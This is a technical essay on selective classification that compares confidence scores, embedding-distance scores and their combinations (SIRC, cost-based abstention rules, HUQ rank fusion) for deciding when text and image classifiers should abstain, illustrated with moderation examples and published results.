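Distance helps only if the chance of being right still changes with distance when confidence is equal. A correlation between distance and mistakes isn't enough, since the first platform has one too. Combining the signals can also add mistakes: if the first platform gave them equal weight and labelled 1,000 posts, it would make 130 mistakes, compared with 100 using confidence alone.

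The best order still leaves 140 mistakes on the second platform, although 1,500 posts have correct labels and a perfect ordering would leave none. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, attribute the gap between a real score and a perfect ordering to label noise, the limits of the model, ranking errors, small samples and imperfections such as distribution shift. A better score fixes only the ranking errors. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the language model Gemma 3 4B had an excess AURC of 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest. Part of that difference must come from the higher error rate on noisy questions, but it still suggests how far noise can keep any score from a perfect ordering.

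### When confidence is already enough

In their first theorem, Heng and Soh prove that the top-class probability, which is one minus softmax uncertainty, is already an optimal score if, for every input, it equals the model's chance of being right. The proof takes one line, because the assumption makes the score equal to $q(x)$.

This assumption is much stronger than ordinary calibration. On the second platform, the classifier is right on 90% of the posts with a confidence of 0.9 and 60% of those with a confidence of 0.6, so it is perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense. But at a confidence of 0.9, it is right on 95% of near posts and 70% of far ones. Recalibration that maps each confidence value to a new one can't separate those two groups.

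The theorem also covers the logit margin, the gap between the two largest raw class outputs. With two classes, the margin equals the log-odds of the top class, so it ranks inputs in the same order as the top-class probability. With more classes, it is approximately optimal if the classes below the top two have very little probability. Otherwise, the margin and the top-class probability can rank inputs differently. For example, the probabilities (0.6, 0.4, 0) have a margin of log 1.5 = 0.41, while (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have a larger margin, log 2 = 0.69, despite the lower top probability. An advantage of the margin is that dividing all the raw outputs by a temperature never changes the order of the margins, but it can change the order of top-class probabilities when there are three or more classes.

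One can test whether the embedding holds any information beyond confidence. Rabanser and Papernot trained image classifiers on 80% of the training data, then used the remaining 20% to train a small network that predicts from the embedding whether the classifier is wrong. If this network predicts errors no better than the classifier's own confidence does, the embedding has little to add. On CIFAR-10, a simple dataset with ten image classes, the network's advantage over confidence barely grew as the classifier trained. On CIFAR-100 and on photographs of car models, the advantage grew substantially for an ordinary softmax classifier, but hardly at all for an average of five separately trained networks.

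The test can overstate the benefit. Rabanser and Papernot measure the advantage in squared error, and an overconfident classifier scores poorly on it even if its ranking is perfect. Anyone running this test should first recalibrate the confidence, or compare the resulting rankings directly.

### Distances to known mistakes

The usual distance scores measure how common an input is in the training data, regardless of whether the model handles such inputs well. Heng and Soh change them to match the ratio. They run the classifier on its labelled training set and split the embeddings into those it got right and those it got wrong. For each group they compute one centre per class and a shared covariance. The new score is the difference between the two Mahalanobis distances:

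$$s_{\Delta\mathrm{MD}}(z) = \mathrm{MD}^{w}(z) - \mathrm{MD}^{c}(z)$$

Here $\mathrm{MD}^{c}$ and $\mathrm{MD}^{w}$ are the squared distances to the nearest centre of correct and incorrect examples, respectively. A high score is a reason to answer. If the embeddings of each group follow a Gaussian, the squared distance is minus twice the log density plus a constant. The difference is then twice the log of $p_c/p_w$ plus another constant, which makes the score optimal. The proof assumes a single Gaussian for each group. With several classes, each group is a mixture, and the nearest centre only approximates its density.

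The second version drops the Gaussian assumption. Let $u_k$ be the distance to the k-th nearest correct example and $v_k$ the distance to the k-th nearest incorrect one. In $d$ dimensions, a ball that just reaches the k-th neighbour has a volume proportional to $u_k^d$, so the local density of correct examples is roughly proportional to $1/u_k^d$. The log ratio of the two densities is then $d(\log v_k - \log u_k)$ plus a constant. In practice, averaging over the $k$ nearest neighbours works slightly better:

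$$s_{\Delta\mathrm{NN}}(z) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log v_i - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log u_i$$

The version that uses only the k-th neighbour becomes optimal as both groups grow without limit, provided that $k$ also grows but shrinks toward zero as a share of each group. Heng and Soh use 25 to 50 neighbours. Embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, where density estimates of this kind converge very slowly, so optimality in the limit is weak evidence of how well the method works with a real training set.

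These scores no longer directly measure how unfamiliar an input is. An input about equally far from the correct and incorrect examples gets a nearest-neighbour score close to zero, however far it is from both. The Mahalanobis version can still flag remote inputs, but only if the incorrect examples are more spread out than the correct ones. For example, if both groups have the same centre in one dimension, with a variance of 1 for correct examples and 4 for incorrect ones, an input 4 units from that centre scores 16/4 − 16/1 = −12, so the model abstains. With the variances swapped, it would score +12 and the model would answer.

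Both versions also need plenty of mistakes. A network makes fewer mistakes on its training data than on new data, and those mistakes may be of a different kind. This is probably one reason the new scores did poorly by themselves on ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on the same images that supplied the examples.

### Adding a distance to a confidence

Heng and Soh then add the two kinds of score, and justify this with a lemma. If each score is the log of some ratio of densities, $r_1$ for the confidence and $r_2$ for the distance, their weighted sum is

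$$\log r_1(x) + \lambda \log r_2(x) = \log\big(r_1(x)\,r_2(x)^{\lambda}\big)$$

The product on the right is the ideal ratio only if the true densities $p_c$ and $p_w$ factorise in the same way. The simplest case is $\lambda = 1$, when confidence and distance are independent both among correct answers and among mistakes.

Distance and confidence are not independent on either platform in the example, because far posts tend to have low confidence. On the first platform, a confidence of 0.9 has a ratio of 3, while distance alone gives near posts a ratio of 1.75 and far posts 0.65. Multiplying these counts the same evidence twice. At a confidence of 0.9, it gives 5.2 for near posts and 1.9 for far ones, although the true ratio is 3 for both. The combined score still never ranks a 60% group above a 90% group here, but with finer grades of confidence, errors of this size could change the order.

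The lemma also assumes that each score is optimal. If both were optimal for the same two densities, both would be increasing functions of the ratio of those densities, so each score and their sum would rank the inputs in the same order. Adding the scores can help only when at least one of them isn't optimal, a case the lemma doesn't address.

The lemma's use is also limited by scale. Its proof first rewrites each score as a log ratio, and rescaling scores before adding them can change how the inputs are ordered, as squaring the distance ranks did for the ten inputs. The lemma therefore applies only to scores already on a log scale. Rank fusion avoids arbitrary units by adding ranks, but it doesn't put the scores on a log scale. I would treat the lemma as a reason to try a sum of log-odds, and use held-out data to check whether the sum is any good.

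### The gain on Amazon reviews

In their one test on text, Heng and Soh fine-tuned DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, to predict the star ratings of Amazon reviews. They tested it on a mix of familiar reviews and shifted ones, which came from customers absent from the training data. Their normalised AURC is 0 for a perfect ordering and 1 for random abstention, so lower is better, unlike in the version defined earlier.

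The table compares the figures for reviews with those for three image models. The image figures are averages over ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and three variants: newly collected photographs, sketches and corrupted images. CLIP matches images to descriptions of the classes and was not trained on ImageNet's labels, while EVA and ResNet-50 are ordinary supervised classifiers.

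| Score | CLIP | EVA | ResNet-50 | DistilBERT, reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-class probability | 0.479 | 0.264 | 0.226 | 0.401 |
| Logit margin | 0.239 | 0.172 | 0.207 | 0.410 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.619 | 0.284 | 0.977 | 0.750 |
| Mahalanobis, correct minus incorrect | 0.263 | 0.180 | 0.380 | 0.422 |
| Best combination | 0.187 | 0.157 | 0.195 | 0.387 |

On the reviews, separating correct from incorrect examples improves the Mahalanobis distance from 0.750 to 0.422 (lower is better), which is still worse than the plain top-class probability at 0.401. Adding the two gives 0.387 and lowers AURC from 13.9% to 13.6%, or three fewer mistakes in every thousand answers.

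The gain is very small, and it comes from the best of the four combinations that Heng and Soh report. The other three score between 0.394 and 0.401, and the one at 0.401 only equals the top-class probability. Heng and Soh give no error bars. The gain also has little to do with shift, because the same combination improves on the top-class probability by the same amount on familiar reviews alone, from 0.368 to 0.354.

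The improvement on images is far larger, but most of it comes from replacing the top-class probability with the logit margin, which doesn't use distance. For CLIP, where the improvement is largest, the figure falls from 0.479 to 0.187. The combination improves on the better of the two confidence scores by 0.052 for CLIP, 0.015 for EVA, 0.012 for ResNet-50 and 0.014 for the reviews. CLIP may gain the most because it had never trained on the labelled examples, so its mistakes on them resemble its mistakes on new images.

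The number of examples used to fit the distances also matters. With only 1% of ImageNet's labelled images, CLIP's combination of Mahalanobis difference and margin scored 0.638 on the familiar images, much worse than the margin alone (0.246). The nearest-neighbour combination scored 0.229, slightly better than the margin alone.

Pairing the Mahalanobis difference with the top-class probability worked best on the reviews. Based on the lemma, the margin would have seemed a better choice than the top-class probability, because it is closer to a log ratio.

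### Putting a price on unfamiliar inputs

An older line of work keeps familiar and shifted inputs apart and assigns each kind of error a cost. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive the rule that minimises the total cost. The model should abstain when

$$(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})\,e(x) + c_{\text{out}}\,g(x) > c_{\text{in}}$$

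- $e(x)$ is the classifier's expected error, the chance that its best guess is wrong if the input is familiar. Softmax uncertainty serves as the estimate.
- $g(x)$ is a density ratio: how common inputs like $x$ are among shifted inputs, divided by how common they are among familiar ones.
- $c_{\text{in}}$ is the cost of abstaining on a familiar input, and $c_{\text{out}}$ is the cost of answering a shifted one.
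- The remainder, $1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}}$, is the cost of a wrong answer to a familiar input.

Suppose abstaining costs 0.2, answering a shifted post costs 0.3 and a mistake on a familiar post costs 0.5. An ordinary post with $e = 0.05$ and $g = 0.1$ scores 0.025 + 0.03 = 0.055, which is below 0.2, so the platform accepts the label. An ambiguous post with $e = 0.5$ and the same density ratio scores 0.28, and a confidently labelled post with $e = 0.0003$ and $g = 5$ scores 1.5, so both go to a moderator. The rule uses only confidence if $c_{\text{out}}$ is zero, and only the density ratio if $c_{\text{in}}$ and $c_{\text{out}}$ add up to one.

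Confidence can't replace the second term. A classifier trained only on toxic and neutral posts may also receive spam. A post that is equally likely to be toxic or neutral if it isn't spam gets a confidence of 0.5, whether its chance of being spam is 1% or 99%.

This rule agrees with the Neyman-Pearson ratio in one case. Suppose that every answer to a shifted input counts as a mistake, and that shifted inputs are $\rho$ times as common as familiar ones. The chance of being right is then the chance that the input is familiar times the chance of being right on a familiar input:

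$$q(x) = \frac{1-e(x)}{1+\rho\,g(x)}$$

Abstaining when $q(x)$ is below a threshold $t$ is the same as abstaining when $e(x) + t\rho\,g(x) > 1-t$, which has the form of the cost-based rule. The weight on the density ratio, $t\rho$, depends on the threshold and on the proportion of shifted inputs.

The two approaches disagree when the model can answer shifted inputs correctly. The cost-based rule applies a penalty of $c_{\text{out}}$ for answering a review by a new customer, even if the predicted rating is right. The density ratio drops out of the Neyman-Pearson ratio if the model is as accurate on new customers as on old ones at equal confidence. Heng and Soh's target is better for a platform that cares about wrong labels and not about novelty. The cost-based rule makes more sense when new inputs belong to none of the known classes.

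Using embedding distance in the rule requires another assumption, about where shifted inputs lie, because the distance describes only the familiar inputs. If shifted inputs were equally likely everywhere in the embedding space and familiar ones followed Gaussians, the density ratio $g$ would be roughly proportional to $\exp(\mathrm{MD}/2)$. In the first toy example, post B has a squared distance of 16 and post A has 4, so B's density ratio would be about 400 times A's. If the rule added the squared distance itself, B's contribution would be only four times A's. The relative Mahalanobis distance instead assumes that shifted inputs follow a density fitted to background data.

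Choosing a rule requires some guess about how the data will shift. *SCOD* (Franc, Paplham and Prusa, 2024) proves that no method can learn the best rule for every possible kind of shift from familiar data alone. With the same training posts, the shifted posts could fall in one region of the embedding space or in another, and a rule that suits one case fails in the other.

Their method therefore also uses unlabelled inputs, which an operator could record while the system is in use. It trains a classifier on the embeddings to distinguish training inputs from recorded ones, then corrects for the familiar inputs among the recorded ones to estimate $g$. On ImageNet with a difficult set of unfamiliar images, the average cost was 17.5% with softmax uncertainty, 14.3% with the learned density ratio, and 6.4% with a weighted sum of the two.

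This is a far larger improvement than on the Amazon reviews, but half of the recorded sample were unfamiliar images from the same source as the test images. When Franc and colleagues replaced the learned ratio with existing scores that need no such sample, the best sum in their comparison still gave 17.4% on the same images, almost the same as softmax uncertainty alone.

Narasimhan and colleagues also tried their rule with ready-made scores, and the results depended heavily on which score they used. One score was the size of the embedding (the sum of the absolute values of its entries), which tends to be smaller for unfamiliar images. With this score, their rule performed better than top-class probability on all five unfamiliar datasets when the familiar images came from CIFAR-100, but did worse on all eight unfamiliar datasets when the familiar images came from ImageNet.

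### SIRC, a more cautious formula

Before anyone had derived these rules, Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, proposed a formula that uses the second signal only when it is extreme. They named it SIRC, for Softmax Information Retaining Combination. As an uncertainty score, it is

$$U_{\text{SIRC}}(x) = \big(1-p_{\max}(x)\big)\big(1+e^{-b\,(S_2(x)-a)}\big)$$

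The first factor is softmax uncertainty, where $p_{\max}$ is the top-class probability. The second factor depends on $S_2$, a score that is lower for unfamiliar inputs. For $S_2$, Xia and Bouganis use either the size of the embedding or the negative length of the part of it that lies outside the main directions of the training data. The constant $a$ sets where $S_2$ begins to matter, and $b$ sets how sharply. Both come from familiar data alone, with $a$ three standard deviations below the mean of $S_2$ and $b$ equal to one divided by the standard deviation.

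For a typical familiar input, the second factor is $1 + e^{-3} = 1.05$, so the order among familiar inputs stays almost the same as with softmax uncertainty. The factor rises to 2 at three standard deviations below the mean and to 8.4 at five. The design assumes that $S_2$ can't distinguish right from wrong answers on familiar inputs and so should not affect their order. A plain sum of the two scores would change that order even where $S_2$ carries no information.

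In tests with ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet classes, Xia and Bouganis set the threshold so that the model kept 95% of its correct answers. The model then accepted an average of 43% of unfamiliar images with top-class probability and 35% with SIRC and the second version of $S_2$. Switching to SIRC lowered the AUROC for detecting mistakes on familiar images by less than 0.2 points. On one medical dataset, where $S_2$ did worse than guessing, SIRC with entropy in place of top-class probability raised the share of unfamiliar images accepted by less than one percentage point compared with entropy alone.

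This caution is a drawback when the model is very confident, because multiplying a tiny uncertainty by a moderate factor leaves it tiny. Post B had a top-class probability of 0.9997, so its softmax uncertainty was about 0.0003. Post A had an uncertainty of 0.5 and a typical $S_2$. SIRC would rank B as more doubtful than A only if B's $S_2$ were more than ten standard deviations below the mean. Under the cost-based rule, a large density ratio is enough by itself to make the model abstain. Narasimhan et al. and Franc et al. both point out that SIRC is therefore not optimal in general.

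A combination's settings can matter as much as its form. On the difficult ImageNet test, this time with a density ratio learned from purely unfamiliar images, SIRC had a loss of 13.2% with its standard constants, and the weighted sum had a loss of 6.1%. When Franc and colleagues tuned both on the test images, which no operator could do, the losses fell to 6.6% and 5.9%.

SIRC also doesn't always protect against a weak second score. In Heng and Soh's experiments, where $S_2$ was the size of the embedding, SIRC had a normalised AURC of 0.913 with CLIP, nearly as bad as random abstention and far worse than the top-class probability's 0.479. On the shifted Amazon reviews, the two methods performed nearly the same, with SIRC at 0.403 and the top-class probability at 0.401.

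## How can ranks merge a density score with a classifier's confidence?

SIRC and the cost-based rule both combine two scores with different units, so they need constants to balance them, and badly chosen constants can remove the benefit. Rank fusion avoids this problem by discarding the units. It replaces each score with its rank in a reference set, such as "higher than 74% of the training posts", and combines the ranks. The main example for text classifiers is Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification (HUQ), which Vazhentsev and colleagues published in 2023.

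### Why not add the raw scores?

*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) divides a prediction's expected loss into an aleatoric part, which even the best predictor would have, and an epistemic part, which is the actual model's extra loss. In principle, the best score for selective prediction is the sum of the two.

Suppose 80% of annotators would call a post toxic, and the moderation system compares its label with a random annotator's. The best predictor answers "toxic" and is wrong 20% of the time. A model that answers "neutral" is wrong 80% of the time, and this 0.8 chance of error is the sum of an aleatoric part of 0.2 and an epistemic part of 0.6.

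The sum works because both parts are probabilities of error, but a Mahalanobis distance isn't a probability. BERT's embeddings have 768 dimensions, and if the embeddings of a class followed a Gaussian, their squared distances to the class's centre would average 768, with a standard deviation of about 39. With two classes, softmax uncertainty can't exceed 0.5. Adding the raw scores would therefore rank posts almost exactly by distance, because confidence could only change the order of posts whose distances differed by less than 0.5.

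Converting both scores to ranks spreads them evenly over the same range, whatever the shape of their original distributions. Dividing each score by its standard deviation also removes the units, but it leaves the shape of the distribution unchanged. A few extreme distances can then inflate the standard deviation and squeeze the ordinary ones together.

### What a rank keeps and what it discards

Replacing a score with its rank preserves the score's order. Vazhentsev and Khamadeev point out in *Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification improved classification accuracy for ambiguous texts* that this doesn't change how the method works when used alone (apart from any new ties).

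Ranks discard the size of the gaps between scores. Suppose 900 of 1,000 reference posts have a softmax uncertainty below 0.01, as can happen with a very accurate classifier. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 could then move a post up by hundreds of positions, although the classifier still gives its label a 99% probability. A rise from 0.01 to 0.5 would move it up by at most another 100. In a sum of ranks, trivial differences in confidence can therefore outweigh large differences in distance.

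Ranks also have a ceiling, so a post slightly farther out than every reference post gets the same distance rank as one a hundred times farther out. An extreme distance alone therefore can't trigger abstention under a sum of ranks, although it can under the cost-based rule.

Finally, a rank is no longer an estimate of how likely the model is to be wrong. Khallaf and Sharoff tested a weighted rank sum with a multilingual version of BERT that classifies sentences as simple or complex. On English sentences, treating one minus the score as a confidence gave a calibration error of 0.39, compared with 0.15 for softmax. Any rank would give roughly this error, because ranks average about one half by construction, while the classifier was right on about 89% of the English sentences. The result is a reason not to read ranks as probabilities, but it isn't evidence that they order the sentences badly.

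The choice of reference set matters too. Suppose a platform ranks each post within the day's batch, and two posts have these ranks, as shares of the batch:

| | Distance | Softmax | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post 1, normal day | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Post 2, normal day | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Post 1, spam attack | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Post 2, spam attack | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

During the attack, spam doubles the size of the batch. All the spam lies far from the training data, so the distance ranks of ordinary posts halve. Their softmax ranks stay the same, because the spam's softmax uncertainties are distributed like those of ordinary posts. The two posts swap places as a result, although neither has changed. Distance now counts for half as much as before among ordinary posts, just when the platform is receiving unfamiliar inputs. Ranking posts against a fixed reference set prevents this. The set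 should consist of posts the classifier didn't train on, because networks tend to be more confident on their training examples, and ranking against those would give most new posts high uncertainty ranks.

### A weighted sum on the ten inputs

The simplest rank fusion is a weighted sum:

$$U(x) = (1-\alpha)\,R(U_E(x), D) + \alpha\,R(U_A(x), D)$$

Here $U_E$ is the distance or density score, $U_A$ is softmax uncertainty, and $R(u, D)$ is the position of $u$ in the sorted reference set $D$. $\alpha$ is the share of the weight given to $U_A$.

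In the example with inputs A to J, the confident mistake B is 10th by distance and 2nd by softmax uncertainty, so with $\alpha = 0.3$ it scores 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6. The ambiguous mistake H is 5th by distance and 10th by softmax uncertainty, so it scores 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 = 6.5. The table shows the full ranking at five weights, with the three mistakes in bold.

| α | Order, least uncertain first | AURC |
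|---|---|---|
| 0 (distance only) | C J E A **H** D G F **I** **B** | 0.116 |
| 0.3 | C A E J D **H** G F **B** **I** | 0.096 |
| 0.5 | C A E D J **B** F G **H** **I** | 0.096 |
| 0.7 | A C (**B** E) D F J G **I** **H** | 0.157 |
| 1 (softmax only) | A **B** C D E F G **I** J **H** | 0.237 |

Weights of 0.3 and 0.5 give the same AURC, but the model's first mistake differs. It is H at 0.3 and B at 0.5, each answered sixth. At 0.7, B ties with E for third place, and the combination is worse than distance alone.

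The example also shows a weakness of the plain sum, which can let two moderate warnings outweigh a strong one. B lies farther from the training data than any other input, yet at equal weights the model answers it before F and G, which are only moderately doubtful on both signals.

### HUQ's three cases

HUQ uses the weighted sum for most inputs but has separate rules for the most familiar ones. Vazhentsev and colleagues reason that softmax uncertainty is a good guide to mistakes where training data is dense, so distance should have no say there. Elsewhere, they keep softmax uncertainty in the mix because a classifier can generalise to some extent beyond its training data. The procedure for a new input is:

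1. Compute its density score and its softmax uncertainty.
2. If the density score is at or below a threshold $\delta_{\min}$, the input is familiar. If it is familiar and its softmax uncertainty is at or below a second threshold $\delta_{\max}$, its score is the position of its softmax uncertainty among the familiar reference inputs only.
3. If it is familiar but its softmax uncertainty is above $\delta_{\max}$, it is ambiguous, and its score is the position of its softmax uncertainty among all reference inputs.
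4. If it isn't familiar, its score is the weighted sum.

In one formula, with $D_{\text{ID}}$ for the familiar part of the reference set:

$$U_{\text{HUQ}}(x) = \begin{cases} R(U_A(x), D_{\text{ID}}) & \text{familiar and clear} \\ R(U_A(x), D) & \text{familiar and ambiguous} \\ (1-\alpha)R(U_E(x), D) + \alpha R(U_A(x), D) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The rule for familiar, clear inputs requires $R$ to be a position rather than a share. If 200 of 1,000 reference posts are familiar, positions among them go no higher than about 200, which places these inputs near the front of the queue. If $R$ were a share, the most doubtful familiar inputs would score near 1, like the most doubtful inputs overall, which would defeat the purpose of the rule.

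HUQ has three parameters to tune: $\alpha$, $\delta_{\min}$ and $\delta_{\max}$. Vazhentsev and colleagues set aside 20% of the training data and search a grid for the combination with the lowest AURC. The grid has 165 combinations for each trained model: eleven values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, five percentiles of the training distances from 0 to 20 for $\delta_{\min}$, and the 90th, 95th and 100th percentiles of softmax uncertainty for $\delta_{\max}$. (The paper prints these percentiles as "0.2%" and so on, but its plots use them as fractions.)

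Because the familiar region contains at most about a fifth of the training data, at least about four fifths of inputs like those in training get the weighted sum. The share is larger if new inputs tend to lie farther out. In the paper's plots for ELECTRA, a language model similar in size to BERT, with Mahalanobis distance, the chosen $\delta_{\min}$ is zero on three of the eight datasets and between 0.05 and 0.19 on the other five. When $\delta_{\min}$ is zero, no inputs count as familiar, so $\delta_{\max}$ has no effect and HUQ is a weighted rank sum.

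The special rules seem to help on some data. On ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written hateful and harmless statements, HUQ beat softmax uncertainty even with $\alpha$ close to 1, where the weighted sum is almost the same as the softmax rank. The improvement must therefore come mainly from the rules for familiar inputs. But Vazhentsev and colleagues found that the two thresholds generally matter less than the weight.

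### Where the rules meet

HUQ's score can jump when an input crosses from one region to another. Take 1,000 reference posts, of which the nearest 200 are familiar, with $\delta_{\max}$ at the 90th percentile and $\alpha = 0.5$. Assume also that softmax uncertainty has the same distribution among familiar posts as among the rest, so that a post in position 890 overall would be about 178th among the familiar ones. Four nearly identical posts then get very different scores:

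| Distance position | Softmax position | Rule | HUQ score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 890 | familiar and clear | 178 |
| 200 | 901 | familiar and ambiguous | 901 |
| 201 | 890 | weighted sum | 545.5 |
| 201 | 901 | weighted sum | 551 |

The eleven extra softmax positions raise a familiar post's score from 178 to 901, but have little effect on a post just outside the familiar region. The score can also fall when a post becomes less familiar, although it should rise. Moving the ambiguous post from position 200 to 201 lowers its score from 901 to 551. A platform that answers 60% of its posts might send the post at position 200 to a moderator but accept the label of the one at 201.

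One reason to treat the regions differently is that, on the second platform in the earlier example, the best rule also answered near posts with low confidence before far posts with high confidence. But the sudden change at the boundary has no such justification, because the classifier's accuracy doesn't change between positions 200 and 201.

In the ten-input example, a familiar region of 20% contains C and J. With $\delta_{\max}$ at the 90th percentile, neither is ambiguous. They score 1 and 2, and J moves from fifth to second. Both are correct, so AURC stays at 0.096. If $\delta_{\max}$ were at the 80th percentile, which is outside the published grid, J would count as ambiguous. It would score 9 and drop to last, behind all three mistakes, and AURC would rise to 0.139.

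Hybrid Back-Off, a later rank fusion that *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) describes, changes the weight gradually. It combines the rank of a supervised uncertainty score, which learns from labelled examples, with the rank of an unsupervised one. The input's Mahalanobis distance determines how much to rely on each. If $R$ is its distance rank as a share of the training data, the unsupervised score gets a weight of

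$$W = \min(R + 0.5,\; 1)$$

and the supervised score gets the remainder. Suppose an input's supervised rank is 0.2 and its unsupervised rank is 0.8. Its combined score is 0.5 if it lies at the centre of the training data, 0.65 at the 25th percentile of distance, and 0.8 from the median outward. The score has no jumps, and the weights need no tuning.

HUQ treats a large distance as a reason for doubt, but Hybrid Back-Off treats it only as a reason to distrust the supervised score. The model still answers a distant input if both scores give it a low rank. It would therefore answer an input like post B, which is distant but confidently labelled, unless the unsupervised score gave it a high rank.

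### The 2023 experiments

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested HUQ on ELECTRA and BERT, each with about 110 million parameters. Five of their eight datasets concern toxic or hateful language: ParaDetox, ToxiGen, Jigsaw, Twitter and ImplicitHate. The others are 20 Newsgroups, a set of messages labeled by topic, and SST-5 and Amazon, two sets of reviews labeled with five grades of sentiment. The Twitter dataset has no predefined test set, so the researchers built one from tweets on which annotators disagreed strongly. They trained each model five times with different random seeds and tuned HUQ separately for each run.

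The table gives the average AURC for ELECTRA, with Mahalanobis distance as the density score. The values are sums over the test set, so they are comparable only within a row. The last column compares HUQ with the better of its two parts.

| Dataset | Softmax | Mahalanobis | HUQ | HUQ against the better part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox | 27.2 | 11.8 | 11.3 | 4.7% lower |
| ToxiGen | 70.97 | 66.24 | 63.69 | 3.8% lower |
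| Jigsaw | 112.1 | 101.0 | 95.1 | 5.9% lower |
| Twitter | 887 | 913 | 878 | 1.0% lower |
| ImplicitHate | 380 | 386 | 386 | 1.5% higher |
| 20 Newsgroups | 433 | 436 | 383 | 11.6% lower |
| SST-5 | 446 | 459 | 434 | 2.8% lower |
| Amazon | 3,529 | 4,693 | 3,551 | 0.6% higher |

HUQ outperformed both of the scores it combines on six of the eight datasets. With BERT, it also outperformed both on every dataset except SST-5 and Amazon.

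ToxiGen's test set has about 900 texts, so the sums correspond to average selective risks of about 7.9% for softmax, 7.4% for distance and 7.1% for HUQ. On Amazon, with 29,600 test reviews, the averages are 11.9% for softmax, 15.9% for distance and 12.0% for HUQ. Distance is a much weaker signal than softmax there, and in the paper's plots the search gives softmax a weight of 0.9, so HUQ ranks the reviews almost as softmax does.

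Most of these gains are small compared with the variation between training runs. On ToxiGen, HUQ leads distance by 2.6, while the standard deviation over five seeds is 5.5 for HUQ and 7.0 for distance. Both scores rank the same model's predictions in each run, so the difference between them may vary less than these separate standard deviations imply. Vazhentsev and colleagues call the improvements significant, but the count of six out of eight for BERT includes Twitter, where HUQ's AURC was 896.3 and softmax's was 896.7. The large gain on 20 Newsgroups is more convincing because it appears with both models and all three density scores tested.

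HUQ also has an advantage over its parts because it uses labelled validation data to choose its settings. With $\delta_{\min}$ at zero, the grid includes both the distance order ($\alpha = 0$) and the softmax order ($\alpha = 1$), so HUQ can never do worse than either on the validation data. Its small losses on the test sets show that the best settings for one sample aren't always the best for another. Vazhentsev and colleagues also found smaller gains where test texts differed more from the training texts.

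This tuning helps protect against a bad signal. On Jigsaw with BERT, the Gaussian mixture density from Deep Deterministic Uncertainty had an AURC of 224, about three times softmax's 73. HUQ with the same density scored 74. An operator with some labelled examples can include a doubtful density score at little risk, because the search will mostly limit its influence.

HUQ's gains were less consistent when it used robust density estimation, which already captures some of the ambiguity near class boundaries. The table counts the datasets on which HUQ had a lower AURC than both of the scores it combines.

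| Density score | ELECTRA | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Gaussian mixture (Deep Deterministic Uncertainty) | 8 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Robust density estimation | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

On ParaDetox with ELECTRA, robust density estimation had an AURC of 9.0 by itself and 8.9 within HUQ. Switching from Mahalanobis distance to robust density estimation lowered AURC much more (from 11.8 to 9.0) than merging Mahalanobis distance with softmax did (from 11.8 to 11.3). With BERT on the same dataset, robust density estimation and HUQ both scored 8.55, which suggests that the search chose the density score alone.

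A better density score doesn't always help. On Twitter with ELECTRA, robust density estimation had an AURC of 1,066, much worse than softmax's 887, and HUQ, at 905, was still slightly worse than softmax alone. On 20 Newsgroups, robust density estimation and softmax were about equally good separately, and HUQ lowered AURC by 15%. A rank sum works best when the two signals are similar in quality but make different mistakes.

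HUQ can compensate when one of its two signals is misleading, but not when both are. One Jigsaw post that the classifier got wrong had low distance and high softmax uncertainty. Because the post fell in the familiar region, HUQ ignored the distance and flagged the mistake. But two correctly labelled texts, one from ToxiGen and one from Jigsaw, scored high on both signals, so any way of adding their ranks would still have marked them as uncertain.

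Khallaf and Sharoff later found less benefit from the weighted sum, which they used without the special rules for familiar inputs. On English sentences, its error AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.72 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.70 for softmax. On Arabic sentences, the sum and distance both had 0.67 and softmax had 0.64. These differences are well within the variation between the five folds of the data. The sum was about as good as the better signal, with little sign that it was better than both.

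### Should two warnings count more than one?

Adding the two ranks gives the same score to an input ranked first by one signal and last by the other as to an input ranked in the middle by both. This is why B came before F and G in the ten-input example. Combining the ranks differently can correct this, but the choice of method also determines how much extra doubt an input gets when both signals flag it.

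Kotelevskii, Fishkov and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Uncertainty Quantification via Optimal Transport*, rank the signals jointly. They treat each input's scores as a point, with one coordinate per signal. Using calibration inputs, which need no labels, they find the cheapest way to move this cloud of points onto a standard reference cloud. A new input's uncertainty is the distance between its moved point and the origin. In the simplest case, where the signals are unrelated and the reference points are evenly spread, moving the points just turns each score into its rank. The combined score is then the length of the vector of ranks:

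$$U(x) = \sqrt{r_E(x)^2 + r_A(x)^2}$$

With ranks from 0 to 1, an input flagged by only one signal scores 1, an input in the middle on both scores 0.71, and an input flagged by both scores 1.41. In the ten-input example, B would score √(10² + 2²) = 10.2, just above F at 10.0 and G at 9.9. The model would answer all seven correct inputs first, but this perfect order is partly luck because the example is invented and the margins are narrow.

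Kotelevskii and colleagues also object to adding aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty when inputs are unfamiliar. A classifier of handwritten digits has no meaningful class probabilities for a picture of an animal, so its softmax uncertainty, and any sum that includes it, could be anything. This is a good argument when the new inputs belong to none of the known classes. It is weaker for posts that are unusual but still either toxic or neutral, because HUQ's assumption that confidence remains partly informative is more plausible there.

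Their method struggles with unfamiliar inputs because the moved point can't lie outside the reference cloud. Without a correction, inputs far beyond the calibration range can even end up near the middle of the cloud. To prevent this, the researchers add artificial points at five times the largest calibration score for each signal. Ordinary ranks have a milder problem, which is that they stop rising at the edge of the reference set.

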